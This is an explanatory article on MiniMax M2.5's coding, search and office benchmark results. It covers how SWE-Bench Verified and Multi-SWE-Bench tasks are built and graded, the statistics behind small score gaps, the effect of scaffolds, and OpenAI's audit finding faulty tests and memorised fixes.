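# MiniMax M2.5's benchmark results on coding, search and office tasks

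## What MiniMax released and which scores it reported

MiniMax M2.5 is a large language model that the Chinese company MiniMax released on 12 February 2026. It is open-weight, so others can download its trained parameters and run it themselves. MiniMax built it mainly to serve as an agent, a model that repeatedly uses tools such as a command line or a browser, reads the result and decides what to do next. The company's announcement led with scores of 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software; 51.3% on Multi-SWE-Bench, which tests similar work in several programming languages; and 76.3% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web.

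Former employees of SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, founded MiniMax in 2021. The Shanghai firm also makes video generators and went public in Hong Kong in early January 2026. Its share price rose 15.7% after the M2.5 release, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"*. M2.5 was the third model in a quick series, after M2 in late October 2025 and M2.1. MiniMax released M2.7 on 18 March 2026 and has since released M3.

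M2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 229 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 10 billion for each token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Each layer holds 256 small sub-networks, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. MiniMax's technical report of May 2026, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, gives 229.9 billion total parameters and 9.8 billion active ones for the series. The M2.5 files themselves hold 228.7 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' reference page *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*. The context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, is 196,608 tokens. MiniMax trained the model largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned reward.

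MiniMax released two versions: M2.5, which produces 50 tokens per second, and M2.5-Lightning, which produces 100. MiniMax describes them as "identical in capability", so one set of scores covers both. The licence is a modified form of the MIT licence, a permissive licence common in open-source software. The Decoder reported it as plain MIT, but the model's listing on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, labels it "modified". The weights seem to have arrived slightly after the announcement. The blogger mlabonne (2026) could not yet find them on Hugging Face in a note on the release dated 13 February, and the licence file has the same date.

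### How an agent benchmark produces a number

Suppose a task in a coding benchmark is a bug report saying that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The tester places the model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it instructions, tools and a working loop. For its main coding results, MiniMax used Claude Code, a scaffold from the American company Anthropic. The model receives the bug report and the program's files. It searches for the code that handles dates, edits a line, runs the program, gets a second error, edits again and stops. This is one attempt, and the full record of its steps is called a trajectory. A grader then runs a set of tests on the altered code. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, even if the fix was nearly right.

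SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 80.2% corresponds to 401 solved. A model's output is partly random, so results vary between runs. MiniMax averaged four runs for each of its SWE-Bench tests. For example, a model that solved 396, 404, 399 and 405 tasks would average 401.

The score depends on both the model and the scaffold. MiniMax also ran SWE-Bench Verified in two other scaffolds, Droid and OpenCode, where M2.5 scored 79.7% and 76.1%. The best and worst of the three results differ by about 20 tasks, even though the model and the bugs were the same. On long tasks, the scaffold may also apply context management, which means rules for deleting or shortening the agent's history so that it can keep working. This is why MiniMax labeled its BrowseComp score "with context management".

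Some tasks have no tests to run. For a spreadsheet problem, the grader can compare the cells with an answer key, and for a financial model, it can apply a marking scheme written by experts. When good answers may differ widely, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' work. MiniMax used one in its main office test, GDPval-MM, to compare two models' trajectories on the same task and record a win, a tie or a loss.

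Comparisons of this kind yield a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, which is hard to interpret without knowing how ties count. With 50 wins, 18 ties and 32 losses, the win rate is 50% if ties count as nothing and 59% if each counts as half a win. MiniMax reported a win rate of 59.0% for M2.5 but did not say how it counted ties. Some testers instead convert many head-to-head results into Elo ratings, where the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Both measures depend on the opponents, so a 59% win rate can't be compared directly with fixing 80.2% of bugs.

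### The tests and M2.5's scores

The table covers the tests that MiniMax named at the release. Internal benchmarks are those that MiniMax built or adapted and ran itself, and outsiders cannot fully repeat them. MiniMax also ran public benchmarks on its own machines, but others can obtain those tasks and run them.

| Test | What it tests | Who built it | M2.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real Python projects | Outsiders (public) | 80.2% |
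| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder repairs to large code collections | Outsiders (public) | 55.4% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Repairs in languages beyond Python | Outsiders (public) | 74.1% |
| Multi-SWE-Bench | Fixing bugs in several programming languages | Outsiders (public) | 51.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Tasks at a computer's command line | Outsiders (public) | 51.7% |
| VIBE-Pro | Building whole applications | MiniMax (internal) | 54.2% |
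| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | Outsiders (public) | 76.3%, with context management |
| Wide Search | Collecting many facts from many sources | Outsiders (public) | 70.3% |
| RISE | Experts' questions that need deep browsing | MiniMax (internal) | 50.2% |
| BFCL multi-turn | Calling software functions over several turns | Outsiders (public) | 76.8% |
| GDPval-MM | Office tasks, compared by an LLM judge | MiniMax (internal), from OpenAI's public GDPval tasks | 59.0% win rate |
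| MEWC | Excel competition problems | MiniMax (internal), from Microsoft Excel World Championship problems | 74.4% |
| Finance Modeling | Financial analysis in Excel | MiniMax (internal) | None given in text |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | Outsiders (public) | 86.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Outsiders (public) | 85.2% |
| HLE, without tools | Very hard expert questions in many fields | Outsiders (public) | 19.4% |
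| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | Outsiders (public) | 44.4% |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | Outsiders (public) | 70.0% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | Outsiders (public) | 69.5% |

Some of these scores are better documented than others because MiniMax published much of its data as images of charts. The text of the announcement gives only six benchmark results: the three SWE-Bench Verified scores in different scaffolds, Multi-SWE-Bench, BrowseComp and the GDPval-MM win rate. The model card on Hugging Face adds a table for the last six tests above, from AIME25 to AA-LCR. Many readers saw the remaining numbers on websites whose writers had transcribed them.

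Readers can check most of those copies against MiniMax's technical report of May 2026, which lists M2.5's scores next to M2.7's. The benchmarks include SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Bench Multilingual, Multi-SWE-Bench, Terminal-Bench, VIBE-Pro, BrowseComp, Wide Search and RISE. Digital Applied's *MiniMax M2.5* (2026), a guide from launch day, gives the same scores for SWE-Bench Pro and Wide Search.

Two scores in the table, BFCL multi-turn and MEWC, have no such backing. The Decoder, Digital Applied, mlabonne and a launch blurb on hunted.space all give 76.8% for BFCL. Digital Applied and LLM Stats' *MEWC* both give 74.4% for MEWC, which LLM Stats labels as self-reported. This much agreement makes a misreading unlikely, though some of these sites may have copied from one another. In the May report, M2.5 scored 49.8 on MEWC v2 and 33.8 on Finance Modeling Pro. The MEWC v2 score cannot replace the earlier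 one because v2 is a hard subset of 100 problems, whereas the February test had 179. The May report lists Finance Modeling only under its new name, so the 33.8 should not fill the gap in the table.

MiniMax's own figures for M2.5 changed between February and May. The AA-LCR score went from 69.5 to 65.0, the IFBench score from 70.0 to 72.0 and the SciCode score from 44.4 to 43.0. For Terminal-Bench, MiniMax named Claude Code as the scaffold in February and Terminus-2 in May. The May report may also give the wrong score for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. It lists 85.2, which is also M2.5's GPQA-Diamond score, while Hugging Face lists 80.1 for MMLU-Pro. Differences of a point or two between M2.5 and another model therefore deserve little weight unless the same people ran both models in the same way.

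### What MiniMax claimed and what others made of it

MiniMax's broadest claim was that M2.5 is "SOTA in coding, agentic tool use and search, office work" and other economically valuable tasks. SOTA means "state of the art", normally the best result anyone has achieved. MiniMax did not say whether it meant the best of all models or the best on particular tests.

MiniMax's detailed claims were narrower. On coding, it wrote that M2.5 scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified in Droid and in OpenCode, and that it was "on par with Opus 4.5", an older Anthropic model, at building applications. On search, it claimed "industry-leading performance" on tests such as BrowseComp and Wide Search, but named no rival in the text. On office tasks, it reported "significant capability improvements" in Word, PowerPoint and Excel financial modelling, a claim of progress that could be true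 even if M2.5 trailed its competitors. It also reported the 59.0% win rate against "other mainstream models", which it did not name in the text.

The chart that accompanied the announcement compared M2.5 with M2.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on eight benchmarks. Four were coding tests (SWE-Bench Verified and Pro, Multi-SWE-Bench and VIBE-Pro), two covered search and tool use (BrowseComp and the multi-turn part of BFCL), and two covered office work (GDPval-MM and MEWC). Three of the eight are internal, including both office tests, so the chart's only evidence of M2.5's ability at office work comes from tests that MiniMax put together and ran itself. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, has several parts, and mlabonne found it "quite cheeky" of MiniMax to report the multi-turn part alone. MiniMax's notes on its test methods don't describe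 how it obtained the 76.8% on BFCL.

Two short launch notices made stronger claims than the announcement. GMT8 Press' *The global state-of-the-art programming model MiniMax M2.5 is now online* (2026), dated 12 February, called the model "industry-leading" in in-depth research and in productivity work such as Excel and PowerPoint. WaveSpeed AI, which resells access to models, called it "state-of-the-art" for Excel data analysis, deep research, Word documents and slides. Neither gave scores for these claims. The Excel claims can be compared with the MEWC result and the research claims with the search results, but MiniMax's list has no separate score for making slides.

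The press then reported the chart's results as outright wins. The Decoder wrote that M2.5 beats Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at office work and web search, and it attributed the search claim to MiniMax. The announcement contains no such sentence. The claim is also wrong about Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, where Opus 4.6 scores higher than M2.5 in both Digital Applied's comparison and MiniMax's own report from May. The Decoder did add, under the chart, that how the numbers hold up in practice is a separate question. AI Insight Log's *Open-Source MiniMax M2.5 Hits New Year Eve* similarly overstated the coding result by presenting the 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified as a win over Opus 4.6. MiniMax had claimed that win only for Droid and OpenCode, and Digital Applied listed a slightly higher SWE-Bench Verified score for Opus 4.6.

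### Wrong descriptions of the tests

Several websites copied the scores correctly but misdescribed the tests, MEWC worst of all. MEWC stands for Microsoft Excel World Championship, a spreadsheet competition, and MiniMax took the test's problems from the 2021 to 2026 contests. Digital Applied expanded the name as "Multi-environment work completion" and described tasks that span several office applications. LLM Stats expanded it as "multi-environment web challenges", which would make it a browsing test. A reader who trusted either page would take a score on Excel problems as evidence of much broader ability.

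The "multi" in Multi-SWE-Bench refers to programming languages. Digital Applied and VibeCodeHQ's *MiniMax M2.5 Just Dropped* both mistakenly present it as a test of work across multiple repositories (a repository stores one project's code), and MiniMax itself wrote "multi-repo task transfer" in the May report. VibeCodeHQ also credits BrowseComp to Anthropic, though OpenAI created it.

MiniMax does not explain the "MM" in GDPval-MM. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* calls the test a "multi-modal" evaluation, meaning one that involves images or sound as well as text. But MiniMax's description doesn't mention images or sound, and M2.5 handles only text. GDPval-MM is easy to confuse with GDPval-AA, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs models on the same OpenAI tasks and judges the results itself.

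## SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software bugs

M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, 0.7 points below the best headline score at the time, the 80.9% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. It trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6 points in the headline comparison and led it by 0.2 to 0.8 points in three others. These gaps are too small to rank the two models, so the fairest reading is a tie. The benchmark also has serious faults, and eleven days after M2.5's release, OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

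### How a task works

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code in public. Users report bugs there as "issues", and developers propose code changes to fix them in "pull requests", often with new tests to show that the fix works. To build the original benchmark, SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

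The model works on the project's code as it stood before the fix. The projects average 438,000 lines, while the developers' own fixes changed about 33, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. Two sets of hidden tests decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, which catches fixes that break something else. Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task.

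One of the 500 tasks in the Verified set, django-11099, concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user noticed that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django checks each new name against a pattern of permitted characters that ends in a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of the text and also the spot just before a final line break, so "maria" plus a line break gets through. An agent would search the code for the username check and find two such patterns in one file, one for English letters and one that also covers other alphabets. It might confirm the bug by running the check on a name that ends in a line break. The developers' fix replaced the dollar sign in both patterns with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text.

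The agent submits its edit as a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, and the grader applies the patch to the original code. For this task, the fail-to-pass tests have to check that Django rejects a name ending in a line break. The pass-to-pass tests check what already worked, such as accepting ordinary names. Any patch that passes all the tests counts, even if it looks nothing like the developers' fix. An agent that fixed only one of the two patterns would get no credit if the tests cover both.

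Many of the original 2,294 tasks were less fair than this one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the code had to give a warning in the exact words the developers had settled on later, in a discussion the model can't see. To weed out such cases, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. It dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault in the description or the tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks for this or other problems and picked 500 of the rest.

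Most of these 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. Simon Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, listed 231 tasks from Django and 75 from SymPy, a mathematics library, which together make up 61% of the test. A score of 80.2% is therefore good evidence of skill at short repairs in well-kept Python projects, but much weaker evidence of skill on long projects or in other languages.

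### MiniMax's setup

MiniMax did its four runs in Claude Code on its own machines and replaced the default system prompt, the instructions that a scaffold places before every task. It did not include the new prompt in its notes, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs exactly from the announcement.

Changing the prompt can raise a model's score by about as much as the gap between M2.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a score of 80.84%, and 81.4% with a modified prompt. The modified prompt told the model to use tools "ideally more than 100 times", write its own tests before attempting the problem and look for root causes. MiniMax also used its own prompt, but we can't tell how much it gained from this because it published no score for M2.5 in Claude Code with the default prompt.

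### Where the rivals' scores came from

In transcriptions of MiniMax's chart, M2.5 scores 80.2, compared with 80.8 for Opus 4.6, 80.0 for GPT-5.2 and 78 for Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax describes in its notes how it ran M2.5 but does not say who ran the other models.

The first two figures match what Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Anthropic's 80.84% for Opus 4.6 is an average over 25 runs at the model's maximum effort setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives 80.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, also at the maximum setting. MiniMax had already used that 80.0 in the table it published with M2.1 in December 2025, which survives in full in DeepInfra's copy, *MiniMax M2.1*. The same table gives 80.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, again Anthropic's own figure. It seems safe to conclude that MiniMax copied these numbers and did not run the models itself.

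Gemini 3 Pro is the exception, because MiniMax's score for it differs from Google's. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gives it 76.2%, and Anthropic used the same figure in its comparison. MiniMax listed 78.0 in the M2.1 table and 78 in the M2.5 chart. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* gives 78% as the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a different model built for speed, so MiniMax may have mixed up the two. Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* describes Flash as "outperforming 3 Pro's agentic coding skill (78% on SWE-bench Verified)", which could be misread as giving Pro's score. The other possibility is that MiniMax ran Gemini 3 Pro itself and got 78. If MiniMax did mix up the models, it understated M2.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which would be 4.0 points rather than 2.2.

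The headline comparison therefore sets MiniMax's run of M2.5, in Claude Code with MiniMax's prompt, against runs that Anthropic and OpenAI made under settings they chose. AI companies commonly compare scores this way, but it means the 0.6-point gap between M2.5 and Opus 4.6 is a difference between whole setups, of which the model is only one part. When the research group Epoch AI ran some of the same models in its own scaffold, it got lower scores than their makers did: 79% for Opus 4.6, 77% for Opus 4.5 and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro.

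### The same models in other scaffolds

MiniMax also reported scores for M2.5 and Opus 4.6 in Droid, Factory's commercial coding agent, and in OpenCode, an open-source one. These comparisons are fairer than the headline one because both models ran in the same software and MiniMax used the default prompts. A week after M2.5's release, SWE-bench's maintainers made a similar comparison by running current models in mini-SWE-agent, their own simple scaffold.

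| Scaffold | Who ran it | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | M2.5's lead | In tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with MiniMax's prompt (M2.5); Anthropic's own setup (Opus 4.6) | Each maker | 80.2% | 80.8% | −0.6 | −3 |
| Droid | MiniMax | 79.7% | 78.9% | +0.8 | +4 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 76.1% | 75.9% | +0.2 | +1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | The benchmark's maintainers | 75.8% | 75.6% | +0.2 | +1 |

MiniMax did not say how many times it ran the models in Droid and OpenCode. It was probably more than once, because a single run over 500 tasks can only give a multiple of 0.2%, and all four of these scores end in an odd digit. MiniMax implied, but did not state, that it ran Opus 4.6 itself.

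M2.5's score varies by up to 4.4 points across the four scaffolds, while M2.5 and Opus 4.6 differ by at most 0.8 points on the same scaffold. From Droid to OpenCode, M2.5 lost 3.6 points and Opus 4.6 lost 3.0, so the drop comes more from OpenCode than from either model. MiniMax published these runs to show that M2.5 also works well in scaffolds unlike those it trained in. The results support that, at least to the extent that M2.5's score fell only slightly more than Opus 4.6's.

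Scaffolds used to matter far more. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% in an early scaffold to 28.3% in the best one. A four-point difference is small by comparison, but still large next to the differences companies advertise.

### The 75.8% on the model page

The M2.5 page on Hugging Face shows MiniMax's 80.2% in its text and 75.8% in a separate list of evaluation results. Both are genuine. The 75.8% comes from the benchmark's official leaderboard and is the mini-SWE-agent result in the table above.

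The leaderboard's maintainers ran their own test, which differs from MiniMax's in several ways. The model works only through a command line, whereas Claude Code also offers separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Every model gets the same system prompt. The scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests one attempt per task rather than an average of several. Willison considered the shared prompt important for a fair comparison, but noted that it leaves out whatever a model gains from a better scaffold or a prompt written for it. The 75.8% is the better figure for comparing M2.5 with other models, though a developer who plans to use it in Claude Code may learn more from the 80.2%.

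The run is also the best outside support for MiniMax's claim. In the top ten that Willison reproduced, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%. M2.5 tied for second with Gemini 3 Flash at 75.8%, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 75.6% and GPT-5.2 at 72.8%. Three other Chinese models followed: GLM-5 at 72.8%, Kimi K2.5 at 71.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 70.8%. The run did not include GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's strongest coding model at the time.

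In a plain scaffold, M2.5 scored 4.4 points below MiniMax's figure. Opus 4.5 scored 4.1 points below Anthropic's figure, Opus 4.6 5.2 points below, and GPT-5.2 7.2 points below OpenAI's. If MiniMax had tuned its setup unusually hard for this test, M2.5 would probably have dropped further than the other models.

### How much 0.6 points means

On 500 tasks, 0.6 points is three tasks. Whether three tasks mean anything depends on how far chance alone would move the scores.

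The choice of tasks is one source of random variation in the score. The 500 tasks are a sample of all the bugs that could have been included, and a different 500 would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this deviation, and for a share *p* measured on *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For M2.5 that is √(0.802 × 0.198 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% interval, about two standard errors in each direction, runs from roughly 76.7% to 83.7%. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.5 points, or four times the gap.

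Averaging four runs does little about this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M2.5 always solves 380 of the tasks, never solves 78 and solves the other 42 half the time, for a long-run score of 80.2%. Luck on those 42 tasks would typically move a single run's score by about 0.65 points and a four-run average by about 0.3. But the other 458 tasks have the same result in every run, and a new set of bugs would contain a different mix of easy and impossible ones. In this example the total standard error is 1.78 points with one run and 1.69 with four, and it would never fall below 1.66 however many runs MiniMax made.

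If only these 500 tasks matter, the sampling of tasks adds no uncertainty, and only the random variation between runs remains. If Opus 4.6's score varied as much between runs as M2.5's does in the invented example, the 0.6-point gap would be a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive. But differences in prompt, scaffold and effort setting would then matter even more, and any of them could produce a 0.6-point gap.

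Because both models were tested on the same tasks, a paired comparison can be more precise. Tasks that both solved or both failed cancel out, leaving only those that one model solved and the other failed. If, in one run each, Opus 4.6 alone solved 23 tasks and M2.5 alone solved 20, the standard error of the difference would be about √43 ≈ 6.6 tasks, or 1.3 points. That is half the error of the unpaired comparison, but still twice the gap between the two scores.

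Even the most lopsided split would not show that Opus 4.6 is better. If it alone solved three tasks and M2.5 alone solved none, two equally good models would still produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time. The split would have to be six to none for that probability to fall below the usual 5% threshold. A paired test over several runs could detect smaller differences, but it needs results for each task, and MiniMax's announcement gives only averages.

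By the same arithmetic, M2.5's leads of four tasks in Droid and one in OpenCode do not show that it is better than Opus 4.6. Its lead in three scaffolds adds little evidence, since all three runs used the same 500 bugs and are not independent. M2.5's three-point lead over GPT-5.2 on the leaderboard is also weak evidence, because it is only a little more than one standard error without pairing.

### Why OpenAI gave up on the test

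OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It concluded that many hidden tests reject correct solutions and that models have seen some of the answers in training.

For the audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that a correct solution need not have. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, load a function called `get_annotation`. The issue does not give that name, so a model that fixes the problem but picks another name fails. In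 26 more tasks, the tests cover features that are not in the description. For example, one SymPy fix resolved three separate issues, but the model is shown only one and tested on all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the real share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the error rate at only 5–10%, based on an earlier estimate, but also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

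If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. M2.5 and its rivals were close to that score in February 2026. This is another reason not to read much into a gap of three tasks. Strong models differ mostly on the hard tasks, where the faults are concentrated, so a small lead may depend on which model happened to guess a hidden function name.

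The evidence that models saw the tasks in training is more striking. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter in its written reasoning, along with the approximate version of Django that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce fixes or details of the descriptions for some tasks. Given only the label django-11099, which refers to the username bug described above, Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct change from the dollar sign to `\Z` in both patterns, with the right file and line numbers.

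OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks each model could recite, so the effect on scores is unclear. It also had some interest in the conclusion, because Anthropic led on SWE-Bench Verified, while OpenAI had claimed the best result for GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it recommended. Still, readers can check the examples line by line against the public fixes, and the examples include OpenAI's own model.

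None of this tested M2.5, so OpenAI's evidence does not establish whether the model had seen the answers. There is reason to suspect it had, because the fixes have been public for years and MiniMax trained M2.5 in more than 200,000 real-world coding environments. MiniMax did not say in its announcement whether it excluded the test's 12 projects from that training. When Jimenez and colleagues trained a small model of their own in 2023, they used 37 other projects to avoid overlap with the test.

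New tasks offer a partial check, because a model cannot have memorised a fix that nobody had written when it was trained. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports results on 57 fresh GitHub tasks from the February 2026 round of the SWE-rebench benchmark. M2.5 solved 54.6%, against 65.3% for Opus 4.6 and 64.4% for GPT-5.2 at a medium setting. DeepSeek V3.2 scored six points above M2.5 here, though it was five points below it on the SWE-Bench Verified leaderboard. We would expect this pattern if M2.5 had benefited more than its rivals from familiar tasks. But with only 57 tasks, the standard error of M2.5's score alone is 6.6 points, and the gap to Opus 4.6 could be partly luck.

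Scores on SWE-Bench Verified have risen far above those of February. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that the testing firm has now archived, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all run in mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI's best score is only 83%, perhaps because it ran different models or used a different setup. A model that scores 97.0% has solved 485 of the 500 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. Either the reviewers were too strict about what a model can work out from the description, or the newest models learned the hidden requirements in training. Vals AI's scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

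## Multi-SWE-Bench and the other coding tests MiniMax ran

M2.5 scored 51.3% on Multi-SWE-Bench, one point more than Claude Opus 4.6. The lead is too small to show that M2.5 is the better model, but the two are about level at repairing software in languages other than Python. On two other tests of repairing existing code, M2.5 came within four points of Opus 4.6. It was 14 points behind at command-line work and 17 points behind at writing whole Python libraries.

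The scores below come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, which repeats M2.5's February results and adds NL2Repo. The February chart did not include Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the paper, MiniMax ran the three SWE-Bench tests and NL2Repo in Claude Code for every model except GPT-5.4, which it ran in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex.

| Test | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | M2.5 minus Opus 4.6 |
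|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-Bench | 51.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 49.0 | – | +1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 70.5 | – | −3.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 54.2 | −1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 68.5 | −13.7 |
| VIBE-Pro | 54.2 | 55.6 | 56.1 | – | 41.0 | −1.4 |
| NL2Repo | 26.6 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 46.8 | 35.9 | −17.1 |

### What Multi-SWE-Bench contains

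A team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Multi-SWE-Bench because SWE-bench covers only Python. Their paper, *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), describes 1,632 tasks from 39 projects: 428 in Go, 356 in JavaScript, 239 in Rust, 224 in TypeScript, 129 in C++, and 128 each in C and Java.

The Multi-SWE-bench team chose popular projects that they could build and test, and collected pull requests by the same rules as SWE-bench. For each pull request, they set up a container, an isolated environment with the right compiler and libraries. They then ran the project's full set of tests on the old code, again with the new tests added, and a third time with both the new tests and the developers' fix. They kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests, which left 2,456 candidates. The team hired 68 annotators, each with at least two years' experience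 in the task's programming language, to judge whether the issue was clear and the tests covered it. Two annotators checked each task, and the team dropped about a third of the candidates. The process took about a year.

Grading works as in SWE-bench. Each task stays within one project's repository, although some websites and MiniMax's own technical report describe the tasks differently. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can fix a Go or Rust program, but not that it can coordinate a change between a company's server code and its separate phone app.

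Multi-SWE-Bench's tasks are harder than those in SWE-Bench Verified. Annotators estimated that 608 of them (37%) would take a developer more than an hour, against 9% in Verified. The fixes are also larger, averaging 807 changed lines in about 26 files for the hard TypeScript tasks, compared with 56 lines in two files for the hard Python tasks in Verified. In April 2025, the best combination the team tried was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. It solved 52.2% of the Python tasks in Verified but only 151 of the 1,632 tasks in Multi-SWE-Bench, or 9.3%. Ten months later, M2.5 scored 51.3%, or about 837 tasks.

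### The one-point lead

mlabonne called M2.5's result first place, and it was the highest score in MiniMax's comparison. Digital Applied's *MiniMax M2.5* gives 42.7% for Gemini 3 Pro from the February figures and nothing for GPT-5.2. MiniMax's table for M2.1 has 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. By May, Sonnet 4.6 had cut the lead to 0.3 points.

M2.5's lead over Opus 4.6 is about 16 of the 1,632 tasks, or about 1 percentage point. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, well above the lead. Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, but the lead would probably still not be statistically significant. With a single run of each model, a 16-task lead passes the usual 5% threshold only if the models disagree on at most about 66 tasks (4%), and two models that each fail half the test are likely to disagree on far more.

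The tasks are also unevenly spread. Just over half come from three projects: GitHub's command-line tool (397), the web framework Svelte (272) and the interface library Material UI (174). M2.5 could have gained its whole lead by solving an extra 4% of the tasks from GitHub's tool, which would be little evidence of how well it handles Rust or Java. MiniMax published no scores by language or project, so outsiders can't check where the lead came from.

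It is also unclear whether MiniMax ran the full set. The method notes in its announcement give the scaffold and the number of runs, but not the number of tasks. Readers can't infer that number from the scores, because almost any number of tasks could produce the same four-run average when rounded to one decimal place. If MiniMax used a subset of 400 tasks, for example, the standard error of the difference would double to about 3.5 points, and the lead would be even weaker evidence that the models differ.

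The 8.6-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro, however, is nearly five standard errors on the full set and would still be more than two on 400 tasks. So M2.5 was probably ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on this test and about level with the best Claude models.

### Training tasks from GitHub pull requests

MiniMax wrote that M2.5's performance in multilingual coding was "especially pronounced". The most likely cause is that MiniMax produced training tasks in much the same way that ByteDance built Multi-SWE-Bench.

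*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes six stages. Suppose a developer fixed a crash in a Rust program and added a test for it.

1. MiniMax collects the accepted pull request and its linked issue from GitHub, and discards pull requests without suitable tests.
2. An agent builds a container in which the program runs. If the build fails because of, for example, the wrong compiler version, the agent reads the error, edits the build script and tries again. MiniMax found this step less reliable outside Python, where each language has its own compilers and test tools, so it gave the agent expert guidance.
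3. MiniMax labels the pull request by type, here a bug fix. Other types include new features and speed improvements.
4. The type determines the reward. For a bug fix, MiniMax uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as SWE-bench does, and first confirms that the developer's own fix passes them. For a new feature it uses the newly added tests, and for a speed improvement it looks for tests that show a stable difference in performance.
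5. A model compares the issue with the tests and fills in missing details, so that the task is fair.
6. MiniMax turns the result into further tasks. It may add a second bug, merge neighbouring changes into one longer job, ask the agent to review the code, or ask it to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

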